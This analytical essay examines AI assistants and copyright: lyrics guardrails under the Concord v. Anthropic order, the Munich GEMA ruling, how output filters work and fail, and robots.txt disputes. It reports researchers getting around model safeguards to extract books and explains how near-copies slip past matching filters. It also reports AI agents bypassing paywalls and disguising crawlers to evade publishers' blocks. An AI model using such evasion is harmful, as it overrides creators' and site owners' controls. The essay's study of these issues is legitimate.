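OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported the assessment of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference because users could already do much the same. This is only partly right. Under the 2025 version, the user and the model agreed in advance on the scope of a task, including which side effects were acceptable, but within that scope the model still had to keep disruption low for other people as well as for the user. The agent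 now has more reason to obey a buyer who tells it to check the shop's page every second, whatever the load on the server. Other rules still require it to refuse if the checking amounts to an attack on the site.

OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law and the exposure of private information. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse because the new text gives less prominence to preventing physical harm. For absent third parties, the two changes seem to widen the gap in protection between those with a legal right and those without one. A songwriter can still count on a firm rule, while a shop whose terms no statute supports depends more on defaults, which the user can override.

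Under another addition, the model must not get round restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. This probably concerns limits set by people who can instruct the model, since Mowshowitz discusses it together with the duty to follow the letter and spirit of instructions. If eBay blocks an agent and the agent then sends users to copies of eBay's listings, the addition probably doesn't apply, because eBay can't instruct the model.

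The new text is more helpful on warnings. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and to point out those consequences when appropriate, but to leave the decision to the user. In the boots case, this supports telling the buyer about the shop's ban, then placing the order if the buyer still wants it.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all support the same reply. Such examples don't show what to do when the considerations conflict. This is a serious fault by OpenAI's own standard, because OpenAI wrote in March that its examples often use hard prompts near an important boundary. It would be especially serious for creators, because the rule is so short that it has to be explained mostly through examples. A subscriber who wants an article, a library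 with a licence and a songwriter who has lost her own lyrics would make better examples than a stranger who asks for a whole song.

Easy examples could also make the models look better than they are. OpenAI tests its models' compliance with the Model Spec using a small number of representative scenarios for as many of the document's statements as possible. If those scenarios resembled the published examples, a model could do well on them and still treat a subscriber badly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so one odd refusal or one page of lyrics is weak evidence of what the company intends.

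### Other providers

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers around the world have begun publishing documents like OpenAI's, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Providers also have usage policies, but these mainly cover what customers may do with a model. A usage policy can forbid copyright infringement without settling whether the model should print a song's lyrics when someone asks.

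The clearest contrast is with Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as more concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the difference. The character-based approach has an advantage for a library assistant, because a model that uses judgement could believe a developer who plausibly claims to have a licence, but it could also believe one who is lying. A firm rule treats both developers alike and is easier to predict, which matters to a business deciding whether to build on the model.

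## Song lyrics and copyright filters in chat assistants

A court order requires Anthropic to keep filters on the song lyrics that Claude prints. Music publishers obtained the order in January 2025, with Anthropic's agreement. It gives the publishers a formal say in what an assistant tells its users, who had no part in the negotiation.

### The agreement on Claude's guardrails

Concord, Universal, ABKCO and other publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 500 songs, alleging that Anthropic had trained Claude on them and that Claude reproduced them for people who asked. The publishers also requested a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic while the case continued. By the time Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on the injunction in California, Anthropic had measures it called guardrails, which were meant to keep Claude from reproducing protected text.

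The two sides then settled that part of the dispute in *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (Concord Music Group and Anthropic, 2025), which Lee signed. Anthropic must keep its guardrails on existing models and apply consistent ones to the inputs and outputs of new models. It can change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still reproduces their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in quickly.

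Under the agreement, a publisher whose song gets past the filter can follow a procedure and go to a judge, but a user who is refused a lawful answer can do neither. Anthropic also takes a legal risk if it loosens the filter to allow more lawful requests and some lyrics get through too, but takes no such risk if it tightens the filter and blocks more of both. So the order gives Anthropic a reason to err on the side of refusing.

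Music Business Worldwide reported that the publishers later claimed Anthropic, by signing the agreement, "had already conceded the merits of our claims" about Claude's outputs. The agreement expressly rules this out, since neither side admitted fault. A company may keep a filter simply because that is cheaper than arguing about it.

In March 2025 Lee refused the rest of the injunction, which would have barred Anthropic from training on the lyrics. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives her reasons. The ban would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic would have had no clear way to identify them. The publishers' evidence of reputational damage came mostly from Claude's outputs, which the agreement already covered.

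The guardrails therefore helped Anthropic stay free to train on lyrics. They also helped in another case. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and noted that the authors who sued did not allege that any infringing copies had reached users. A filter on outputs can protect a provider's ability to train, which is worth far more to it than the ability to print lyrics.

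### Who is liable when a user asks for a copy

Under American law, a person who makes an infringing copy is a direct infringer, even if they did not know the copy was infringing. Someone else can be contributorily liable for helping or encouraging the infringement, or vicariously liable for profiting from it while having the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

The Supreme Court set the basic limit on a seller's liability for its customers' copying in 1984, in a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Film studios argued that Sony was responsible for customers who recorded films from television. The justices held, five to four, that a company is not liable merely for selling a machine with substantial lawful uses, and that recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Under this rule, Sony did not have to build a recorder that blocked the recording of protected programmes.

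Sony lost contact with a recorder once it had sold it, whereas an internet provider keeps serving its customers and can learn what they do. Record companies relied on this difference when they sued Cox, an American internet provider. In two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement and cut off only 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. It held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Continuing to serve known infringers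 is not enough. (Sony's music company was the lead plaintiff, so Sony won the first case as a maker of recorders and lost the second as an owner of songs.)

Lee at first dismissed the publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic because they had not identified any user who infringed. In October 2025 she allowed an amended version, which alleged that Anthropic's guardrails detected requests for lyrics and notified the company each time. On those allegations, Lee wrote, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", a passage quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. Anthropic's filter had become evidence against it, and a provider that never checked its outputs would have been harder to sue. After *Cox*, knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability, so providers have less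 reason to avoid checking outputs.

In April 2026 Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers dropped both secondary claims in this suit. *Cox* only partly explains this, because the Supreme Court did not consider vicarious liability. A provider that filters its outputs plainly has some ability to supervise its users, and Lee had found it plausible that Anthropic profits when users ask for lyrics. Another copyright owner could still bring a vicarious claim.

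The publishers kept their claim that Anthropic infringes directly, which depends on who makes the copy when a user types a request. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the user does, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers reply in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic chose the training data, and that Claude has printed lyrics for people who never asked for them. Treating those people as the infringers would punish them for copies they could not prevent.

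The publishers have the better argument that Anthropic makes the copy when Claude produces unrequested lyrics, and probably when it produces requested ones too. Someone who asks Claude for a song gets the words from Anthropic's own model, whereas a Betamax user got the film from a broadcaster. But the user chooses which song to copy, and a court could reasonably give that more weight. If the user makes the copy, Anthropic faces little risk after *Cox* from lyrics that users request, provided it doesn't promote Claude for infringement, although a vicarious claim remains possible. If Anthropic makes the copy, it is liable regardless of intent unless fair use applies, so it needs a good filter.

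Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed claims but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

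### The Munich judgment against OpenAI

A German court has held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued the company over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had largely reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I upheld most of GEMA's claims, including those for an injunction and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of the songs to them.

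Hitz (2026) explains in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* that the court held OpenAI liable because a simple prompt was enough to produce the lyrics. This reasoning may leave room for a different result when a user works hard to extract a text. In the ordinary case, though, the court held the developer responsible, as the American publishers want.

The court also found infringement in the model itself, as well as in its answers, because the model had memorised the lyrics. On this view, OpenAI would infringe even if a perfect filter kept users from ever seeing a line. The court accepted that a company can't easily remove a text from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. In practice this may require output filters together with licences or retraining, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA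 v OpenAI)*.

OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, the appeal was still open in July 2026, when GEMA also won against the music generator Suno.

GEMA has made clear that it wants licence fees for training and for outputs, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Getting assistants to refuse is not its main aim. The American publishers also license their lyrics, including to AI companies. A filter protects the value of those licences but doesn't directly pay songwriters. If OpenAI bought a licence that covered outputs, ChatGPT could give the user the lyrics and the songwriter would earn something.

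### How filters work and where they fail

A provider can train the model to refuse by showing it many requests for protected text, each paired with a suitable reply. The model then has to recognise such requests without a list of protected works, so it may refuse an old hymn because the request resembles one for a pop song, or miss a request in an unfamiliar form. The publishers found lyrics in Claude's answers to requests for translations, chords and homework help, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). They also allege that training sometimes made Claude more likely to reproduce lyrics, because Anthropic's human reviewers preferred answers with accurate lyrics to those with inaccurate ones.

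A provider can restrict lyrics through system instructions, the hidden text it gives the model before each conversation, and can change them in an afternoon. Such rules tend to be blunt. The instructions for Claude's web search, which the programmer Simon Willison wrote about in 2025, barred the model from reproducing lyrics in any form and limited quotations to fewer than 15 words. Read literally, this would prevent Claude from printing "Amazing Grace", whose lyrics were published in 1779 and are out of copyright. A model may also stop following an instruction during a long conversation.

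Output matching uses a separate program, rather than the model's judgement, to compare each answer with an index of protected texts and block it if too many words match. The right limit is hard to set. Suppose the program blocks any run of 20 matching words, and the model prints a 300-word song but gets every fifteenth word wrong. The longest matching run is then 14 words, so the song passes, although 93 per cent of the words are the songwriter's. If the provider lowers the limit to 10, the program catches the song but also blocks a critic who quotes two consecutive lines of eight words each.

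Measuring the share of the work used also helps. The critic has used about 5 per cent of the song, which is easy to tell apart from 93 per cent. But 5 per cent of a 100,000-word novel is 5,000 words, about a chapter, so a filter for books also needs a limit on length. Near copies can also get past a filter. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built one that stopped every verbatim copy of training text, but the model still produced slightly altered copies.

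The index causes errors too. A new or obscure song may be missing from it. If it includes a modern anthology, it may contain old poems that anyone can copy. It holds no information about the user, who may have a licence or have written the song.

Some products give users more information or choice than a plain refusal does. When Google's Gemini service stops an answer for repeating existing text, it can give developers "recitation" as the reason. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot can block suggestions that match public code for about 150 characters, but customers can choose to see the matching code and its licence instead. A similar option for text could show readers that a poem is out of copyright, or who licenses a song.

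### What tests have found

A test of copyright filters has to include requests that the assistant should grant, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with requests for protected books and lyrics, works in the public domain, and works protected in some countries but not others. It measured how much text the models reproduced and how often they refused. They often reproduced protected text, and reproduced more when the researchers tried to get around the models' safeguards.

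Liu and colleagues also built a defence that detects a known work in the conversation, searches the web for its copyright status and then tells the model whether to refuse. It greatly reduced the amount of protected text in the model's output. The search is the most useful part because it lets the filter distinguish an old poem from a new song.

In the same year, for *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Jialiang Xu and colleagues gave models passages from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation, and asked them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. Some passages carried a copyright notice, but the models generally did the task anyway.

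This isn't necessarily a failure, because a copyright notice doesn't cancel fair use, just as the notices on DVD covers didn't cancel Norwegian buyers' right to a private copy. Almost every book has a notice, including the copy a student has bought and wants help with. OpenAI's models should presume that users have the rights to text they paste. A model that does this would score badly on the test, so a low score isn't good evidence that a model behaves wrongly.

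The same problem affects a later image test, *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), in which Naen Xu and colleagues gave models 50,000 pairs of pictures and requests. The pictures showed book excerpts, news articles, lyrics and code documentation. Even the best commercial models often ignored visible copyright notices. The test does show that models treat a photographed page much like pasted text, so a filter that reads only typed input would miss the page.

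Image generators have a related weakness. Luxi He and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that generators could draw well-known characters from general descriptions that did not name them. A filter that checks only for names would therefore miss many of these requests.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract novels from four commercial models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. The researchers had to work around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, after which Claude produced up to 95.8 per cent of a book and GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. All four models had evidently memorised some of the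 text, so the differences in their output depended heavily on their safeguards. Providers have since replaced these models, and the figures may not hold for the new ones.

The publishers tested Claude for the lawsuit and report that it gave exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs still in the case when asked directly. Their investigators were looking for infringement, so the test shows that Claude could reproduce the lyrics but not how often it did so for ordinary users. The publishers also found lyrics to songs such as "White Christmas" in answers Claude gave after they had sued. These answers are good evidence that the guardrails sometimes fail, but there are too few of them to estimate how often.

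Researchers have paid far less attention to wrongful refusals than to leaks of copyrighted text, and nobody seems to have published a wrongful refusal rate for the 2026 models. Copyright owners can hire investigators to look for leaks, but no one has a similar incentive to count how often assistants refuse requests for public-domain poems.

### Four requests

When a user asks for the full lyrics of a new song, the assistant should decline. Sites such as LyricFind and Musixmatch pay publishers for lyrics, and an assistant that printed them without a licence would compete directly with those sites. OpenAI has its models decline the same request. The assistant can still help, for example by identifying a song from a half-remembered line.

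A nineteenth-century poem is usually free to print. In the United States, copyright has expired on everything published before 1931. But a poem written in the nineteenth century may have been published much later. Emily Dickinson died in 1886 with nearly all her poems unpublished. Her first editors, in 1890, changed her wording, and a 1955 edition restored it. Harvard University Press claims copyright in the later text. The assistant can print a poem as it appeared in 1890 and mention which version it is. A matching filter that had indexed the 1955 edition might block the 1890 version too, because most of the words are the same. A provider could prevent this by also giving the filter public-domain texts and letting through anything that matches one.

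The third user uploads an English novel and wants it in Finnish. Copyright covers translations, so a Finnish publisher would need permission. A person who has bought the book and wants to read the translation at home does little harm, especially if no Finnish edition exists, though an American court would not necessarily call it fair use. The assistant should translate the novel and, if the user mentions plans to publish, add that this requires the rights holder's permission. A filter that compares the result with the English original will not find a match. The main risk is that the model has memorised a published Finnish translation and reproduces it, which would copy the translator's work without the user knowing. The provider would need published translations in its index to catch this.

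Finally, suppose a critic wants to quote two lines of a song in a review. The assistant should supply them and name the song, since this is very likely fair use. The lines are still copyrighted, so Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated too broad a rule when he testified that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is "against the law".

The publishers' motion cites a 1985 case in which the court held that copying 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000 was not fair use. That case doesn't set a general limit. The manuscript was Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, and a magazine had printed the most newsworthy parts before another magazine could run the extracts it had bought. A review of a released song does no comparable harm to the song's market.

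### What the law requires and what providers choose

No American statute requires a chat assistant to have a lyrics filter. Anthropic must keep one under an agreement that does not bind other providers. Their main legal reason to filter is the risk that courts will treat the provider as the one who makes the copy, as the Munich court did. That risk is serious enough that any provider without a licence would be prudent to block complete lyrics and long passages of copyrighted books.

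The cases give much less reason to refuse anything else. The Munich judgment concerned lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in large part, and it does not require OpenAI to withhold an old poem or two lines quoted by a critic. Anthropic's agreement lets the publishers complain about lyrics reproduced "in whole or in part", but Anthropic may answer that it will not act. None of these rulings obliges a provider to report the user. When an assistant refuses a lawful request, the mistake usually comes from a cheap or cautious filter that the provider chose.

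Providers could correct some of those mistakes by giving users a procedure like the one Anthropic gave the publishers. If the filter blocked a request, the user could point out that the work is out of copyright or that they wrote it. Someone at the company would check and either correct the index or explain the refusal in writing. This would be slow for a single poem, but a correction would help everyone who asked for the poem afterwards.

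## Reading web pages for a user when the publisher objects

A woman sends an assistant a link to a local newspaper's article about a planned motorway and asks whether the route will cross her street. The article is free to read without a login. But the newspaper earns money when people see its advertisements, and it has asked AI assistants to stay off its site.

### What robots.txt asks

Publishers usually state this objection in a file called robots.txt. The file dates from 1994, when crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find) were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website. Koster proposed the file and search engines adopted it, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, but it became a proposed internet standard only in 2022.

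The newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

Each group of rules begins with the name of a program, and the asterisk stands for every program that has no group of its own. This newspaper wants ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for people using ChatGPT, to stay off the whole site. Other programs may visit everything except the subscribers' pages. Operators choose the names of their own crawlers, so the system depends on their honesty.

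*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules in a site's robots.txt file, which are "not a form of access authorization". It advises sites that need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password, and warns that listing a private page in the file tells everyone where to find it. Operators don't have to follow the standard, but its requirements are strict for crawlers that do. For example, if a server fault keeps the file from loading, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

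### Crawlers and single fetches

Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients" and give search engines as an example. Their example of a client that displays a page is a browser. An assistant that opens one article at a user's request falls between the two. It is automated, but it doesn't go on to the site's other pages, and it puts about as much load on the server as one human visitor.

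A crawler may download every article a newspaper has published before anyone asks about one. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, and a site can allow either one without the other. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question calls for it.

Requests from users also differ in who chooses the pages. The woman with the motorway article chose the page herself, so the assistant is doing much the same job as her browser. If she had asked for the latest news about the motorway, the assistant would have chosen the pages, perhaps a dozen of them, and she might never have looked at the list. To a publisher, the assistant would then be closer to a search engine. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT-User covers both kinds of request.

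### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity runs a search engine that uses web pages to answer questions. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and sells them tools for blocking bots. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked those bots by name.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports a test in which the company registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare found that after a site blocked the declared bot, another visitor arrived that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses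 outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* recounts that Perplexity said it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day and suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity. Fast Company Middle East notes that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt, but defended the practice by arguing that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person. According to Montti, Perplexity also complained that Cloudflare couldn't tell such bots from harmful scrapers.

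Perplexity may be right about the volume of traffic, but that doesn't explain how it could describe sites that had blocked it. Cloudflare's staff typed the questions themselves, though, so their test mainly shows what Perplexity did in response to users. It is weak evidence of bulk crawling, despite the word "crawlers" in Cloudflare's title.

Disguising a bot is much harder to defend than ignoring robots.txt. A publisher can still block a bot that ignores the file if the bot gives its real name, but a disguise takes that option away. The bank customers who passed off their browsers as Microsoft's in 2003 did little harm. They made the choice themselves, and the bank still got their business. Perplexity's users, by contrast, probably had no idea how it fetched pages, and the publisher could lose a reader.

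### What providers promise and what their agents do

Providers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a page that a user has requested. Anthropic states that all its bots obey the file, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude. It also states that its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that distinguish people from bots. A separate Anthropic page covers the hosted browsers Claude uses to carry out tasks.

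OpenAI, by contrast, says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that an earlier version of the documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that sites could control through robots.txt. So OpenAI no longer promises the behaviour that Cloudflare praised in 2025. Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores the file, and Google says the same of fetchers that users trigger.

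The best recent figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* summarises its findings for the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15 per cent of the AI page-fetchers TollBit identified reached pages the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed it by name, as did the bots Bytespider and Youbot.

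TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to obey the file. Its figures therefore measure how often bots visit against publishers' wishes, not how often operators break a promise. They also cover only bots that TollBit could identify, so they probably miss disguised ones.

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, a 2025 study by Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University, had a similar limit. It followed 130 self-declared bots on the university's websites for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

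Browsers with a built-in assistant are even harder to count, because their visits look like those of an ordinary person using Chrome. In October 2025, Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center asked two of them, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for a 9,000-word article that *MIT Technology Review* reserved for subscribers. Both produced the full text. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity apps could not, because the magazine had blocked their bots. Atlas's answer appears to conflict with OpenAI's Model Spec, in which the model declines to bypass a paywall.

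Compliance puts a provider at a disadvantage. If Claude stays off a site and ChatGPT doesn't, Claude's users get worse answers, and some may switch. The disadvantage is not small, because in North America 26 per cent of the sites in TollBit's data disallow Claude-User.

### American rulings on circumvention

On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of a federal court in New York held that ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201, the ban on circumventing access controls. He dismissed the circumvention claim in a lawsuit that Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and other sites, had brought against OpenAI over GPTBot, the crawler that collects training material. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the passage in which Stein compares the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

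Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that OpenAI had reprogrammed GPTBot to ignore robots.txt after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected this version too. He reasoned that robots.txt has no effect on a bot unless the bot's creator chooses to heed it, so it can't control access. Ziff Davis's contributory infringement claim survived, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025). The ruling covers only section 1201. Eric Goldman's blog notes that it doesn't settle whether ignoring the file could count as trespass or unauthorised computer access.

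Reddit's suit against Perplexity involves an actual barrier, SearchGuard, which Google uses to test whether visitors to its results pages are human. Reddit, a discussion site, alleges that Perplexity took Reddit users' posts from those pages with the help of a scraping company, SerpApi. In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit also alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

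On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the companies' argument that SearchGuard can't control access to text that anyone can read. He compared the system to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). Perplexity had also argued that merely buying scraped data is not circumvention (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026), but Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

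Google has had less success with its own suit against SerpApi over the same system. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed it in July because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. Reddit had described the terms of its licence to Google in more detail. The judge dismissed Google's amended complaint in November and gave it until 30 November to try again, but did not rule that scraping is lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

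SerpApi has since brought antitrust claims against Reddit. It alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has sent a robots.txt file that allows crawling only to Google, which pays for access, and has sent everyone else a file that forbids it. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo lost the ability to index new posts. If the allegation is true, Reddit was using the file to protect a licensing business. That interest is legitimate, but it gives an assistant less reason to obey the file than a server close to collapse would.

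The people who wrote the posts are also absent third parties. They own what they write, and they may not want what Reddit wants. Reddit lets users delete their posts, which helps them speak candidly about subjects such as addiction. Engelmayer gave weight to this feature because a scraped copy can survive after the writer deletes the original. Someone who has deleted a post about their own illness has a better reason to object than a company negotiating a licence fee.

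The suit was still going on in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit (Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*). For now, an assistant that ignores robots.txt faces little risk under section 1201, but getting past a test for humans carries a serious risk, even if the page is free. The risk is less clear when an agent gets past the test for one user who is allowed to read the page. Engelmayer did not have to consider that case because Perplexity allegedly fed Reddit's posts into a database.

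Publishers therefore have a good legal reason to replace requests with blocks, and blocks are becoming the default. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements for every site that newly joins its service, unless the owner changes the setting. Many owners probably never will, so such a block may reflect Cloudflare's view more than the publisher's, but an agent still should not evade it.

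### Ad blockers and the German courts

Publishers had a similar fight over ad blockers, which also change a page against its publisher's wishes. Adblock Plus, made by the German company Eyeo, stops the browser from loading advertisements and hides the spaces they would have filled. Eyeo lets through advertisements it considers acceptable and makes money by charging large companies for this. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, argued that Eyeo was destroying the income that pays for free journalism and then selling part of it back.

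In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Axel Springer's unfair competition claim against Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus. The court held that Eyeo was not unlawfully obstructing publishers, because each user decides whether to install the ad blocker. It added that publishers could protect themselves by turning away readers who use it.

*Bild* had done this in 2015, when it began asking such readers to turn off their ad blockers or pay. Axel Springer reported that about two-thirds of them turned off their blockers. When instructions for getting past *Bild*'s barrier appeared on Eyeo's forum, a Hamburg court ordered the company to stop distributing them. German law thus let readers remove the advertisements but protected the barrier. American judges have so far drawn a similar distinction between robots.txt and SearchGuard.

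Axel Springer's second suit relied on copyright. The publisher argued that a web page's code is a computer program, from which the browser builds a working version of the page in the computer's memory. An ad blocker changes that version, and German law lets only the copyright owner alter a program. Eyeo replied that the publisher's code stays unchanged and that users may decide what their own browsers display. Eyeo's position gained support in 2024, when the European Court of Justice held that a cheat program for Sony's PlayStation Portable did not infringe copyright by changing values a game had stored in memory, because it left the game's code unchanged.

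Two Hamburg courts accepted Eyeo's argument, but on 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice set aside much of the second decision and sent the case back. It held that the Hamburg judges had not examined closely enough which parts of the code copyright might protect and whether the ad blocker altered them, and it left open whether ad blockers infringe copyright. If Axel Springer eventually wins on this theory, the ruling could also affect translation tools and programs that enlarge text for people with poor sight, because they too change the page in the browser's memory.

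Ad blockers are a useful but imperfect precedent for AI summaries. A reader with an ad blocker still visits the site, sees the newspaper's name and may one day subscribe. They also read the journalist's own words. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to news questions, and 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. A newspaper can reasonably worry that an assistant will attribute claims to it that it never reported.

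### The visit that pays for the page

Publishers' best argument is that a summary can replace the visits that fund the article. Suppose a local newspaper earns $15 in advertising from every thousand visits, and one visitor in a thousand takes out a $60 subscription. Each visit is then worth 7.5 cents on average. If 2,000 people ask an assistant about the newspaper's motorway story, and half of them would otherwise have visited the site, the newspaper loses $75. It pays the reporter who covers council meetings out of many such small sums, and if it stops sending the reporter, the assistant will have no coverage of those meetings to summarise.

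Data on search engines suggest that AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of the visits where one appeared. Google disputed the study's method, and summaries appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle, which could explain part of the gap. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google's search results to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. AI summaries are a likely cause, but Google also changes its rankings, and some people have moved to social media for news.

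These figures don't measure what happens when a user pastes in a link. The woman with the motorway article may have already opened it, found it long and asked the assistant for help, in which case the newspaper has had its visit. The newspaper loses more when someone asks an open question and the assistant reads the newspaper so that they don't have to.

Readers can reply that they have always chosen how to read and have never been obliged to look at advertisements. People skip the advertisements in printed newspapers, and Apple's browser has had a mode that removes advertisements from web pages since 2010. Blind readers listen to pages that publishers designed for sighted people. A friend who has read an article can tell you what it said, and copyright does not protect the facts in it.

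This reply works well for individual readers, but less well for companies that read on behalf of millions of them. A US court drew that distinction in 2013, when it held that Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, had infringed the Associated Press's copyright by sending its customers excerpts from articles. Those customers clicked through to the articles less than 0.1% of the time. A summary in new words is legally safer than an excerpt, but it may keep just as many readers away from the original article.

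### Answering the question about the motorway

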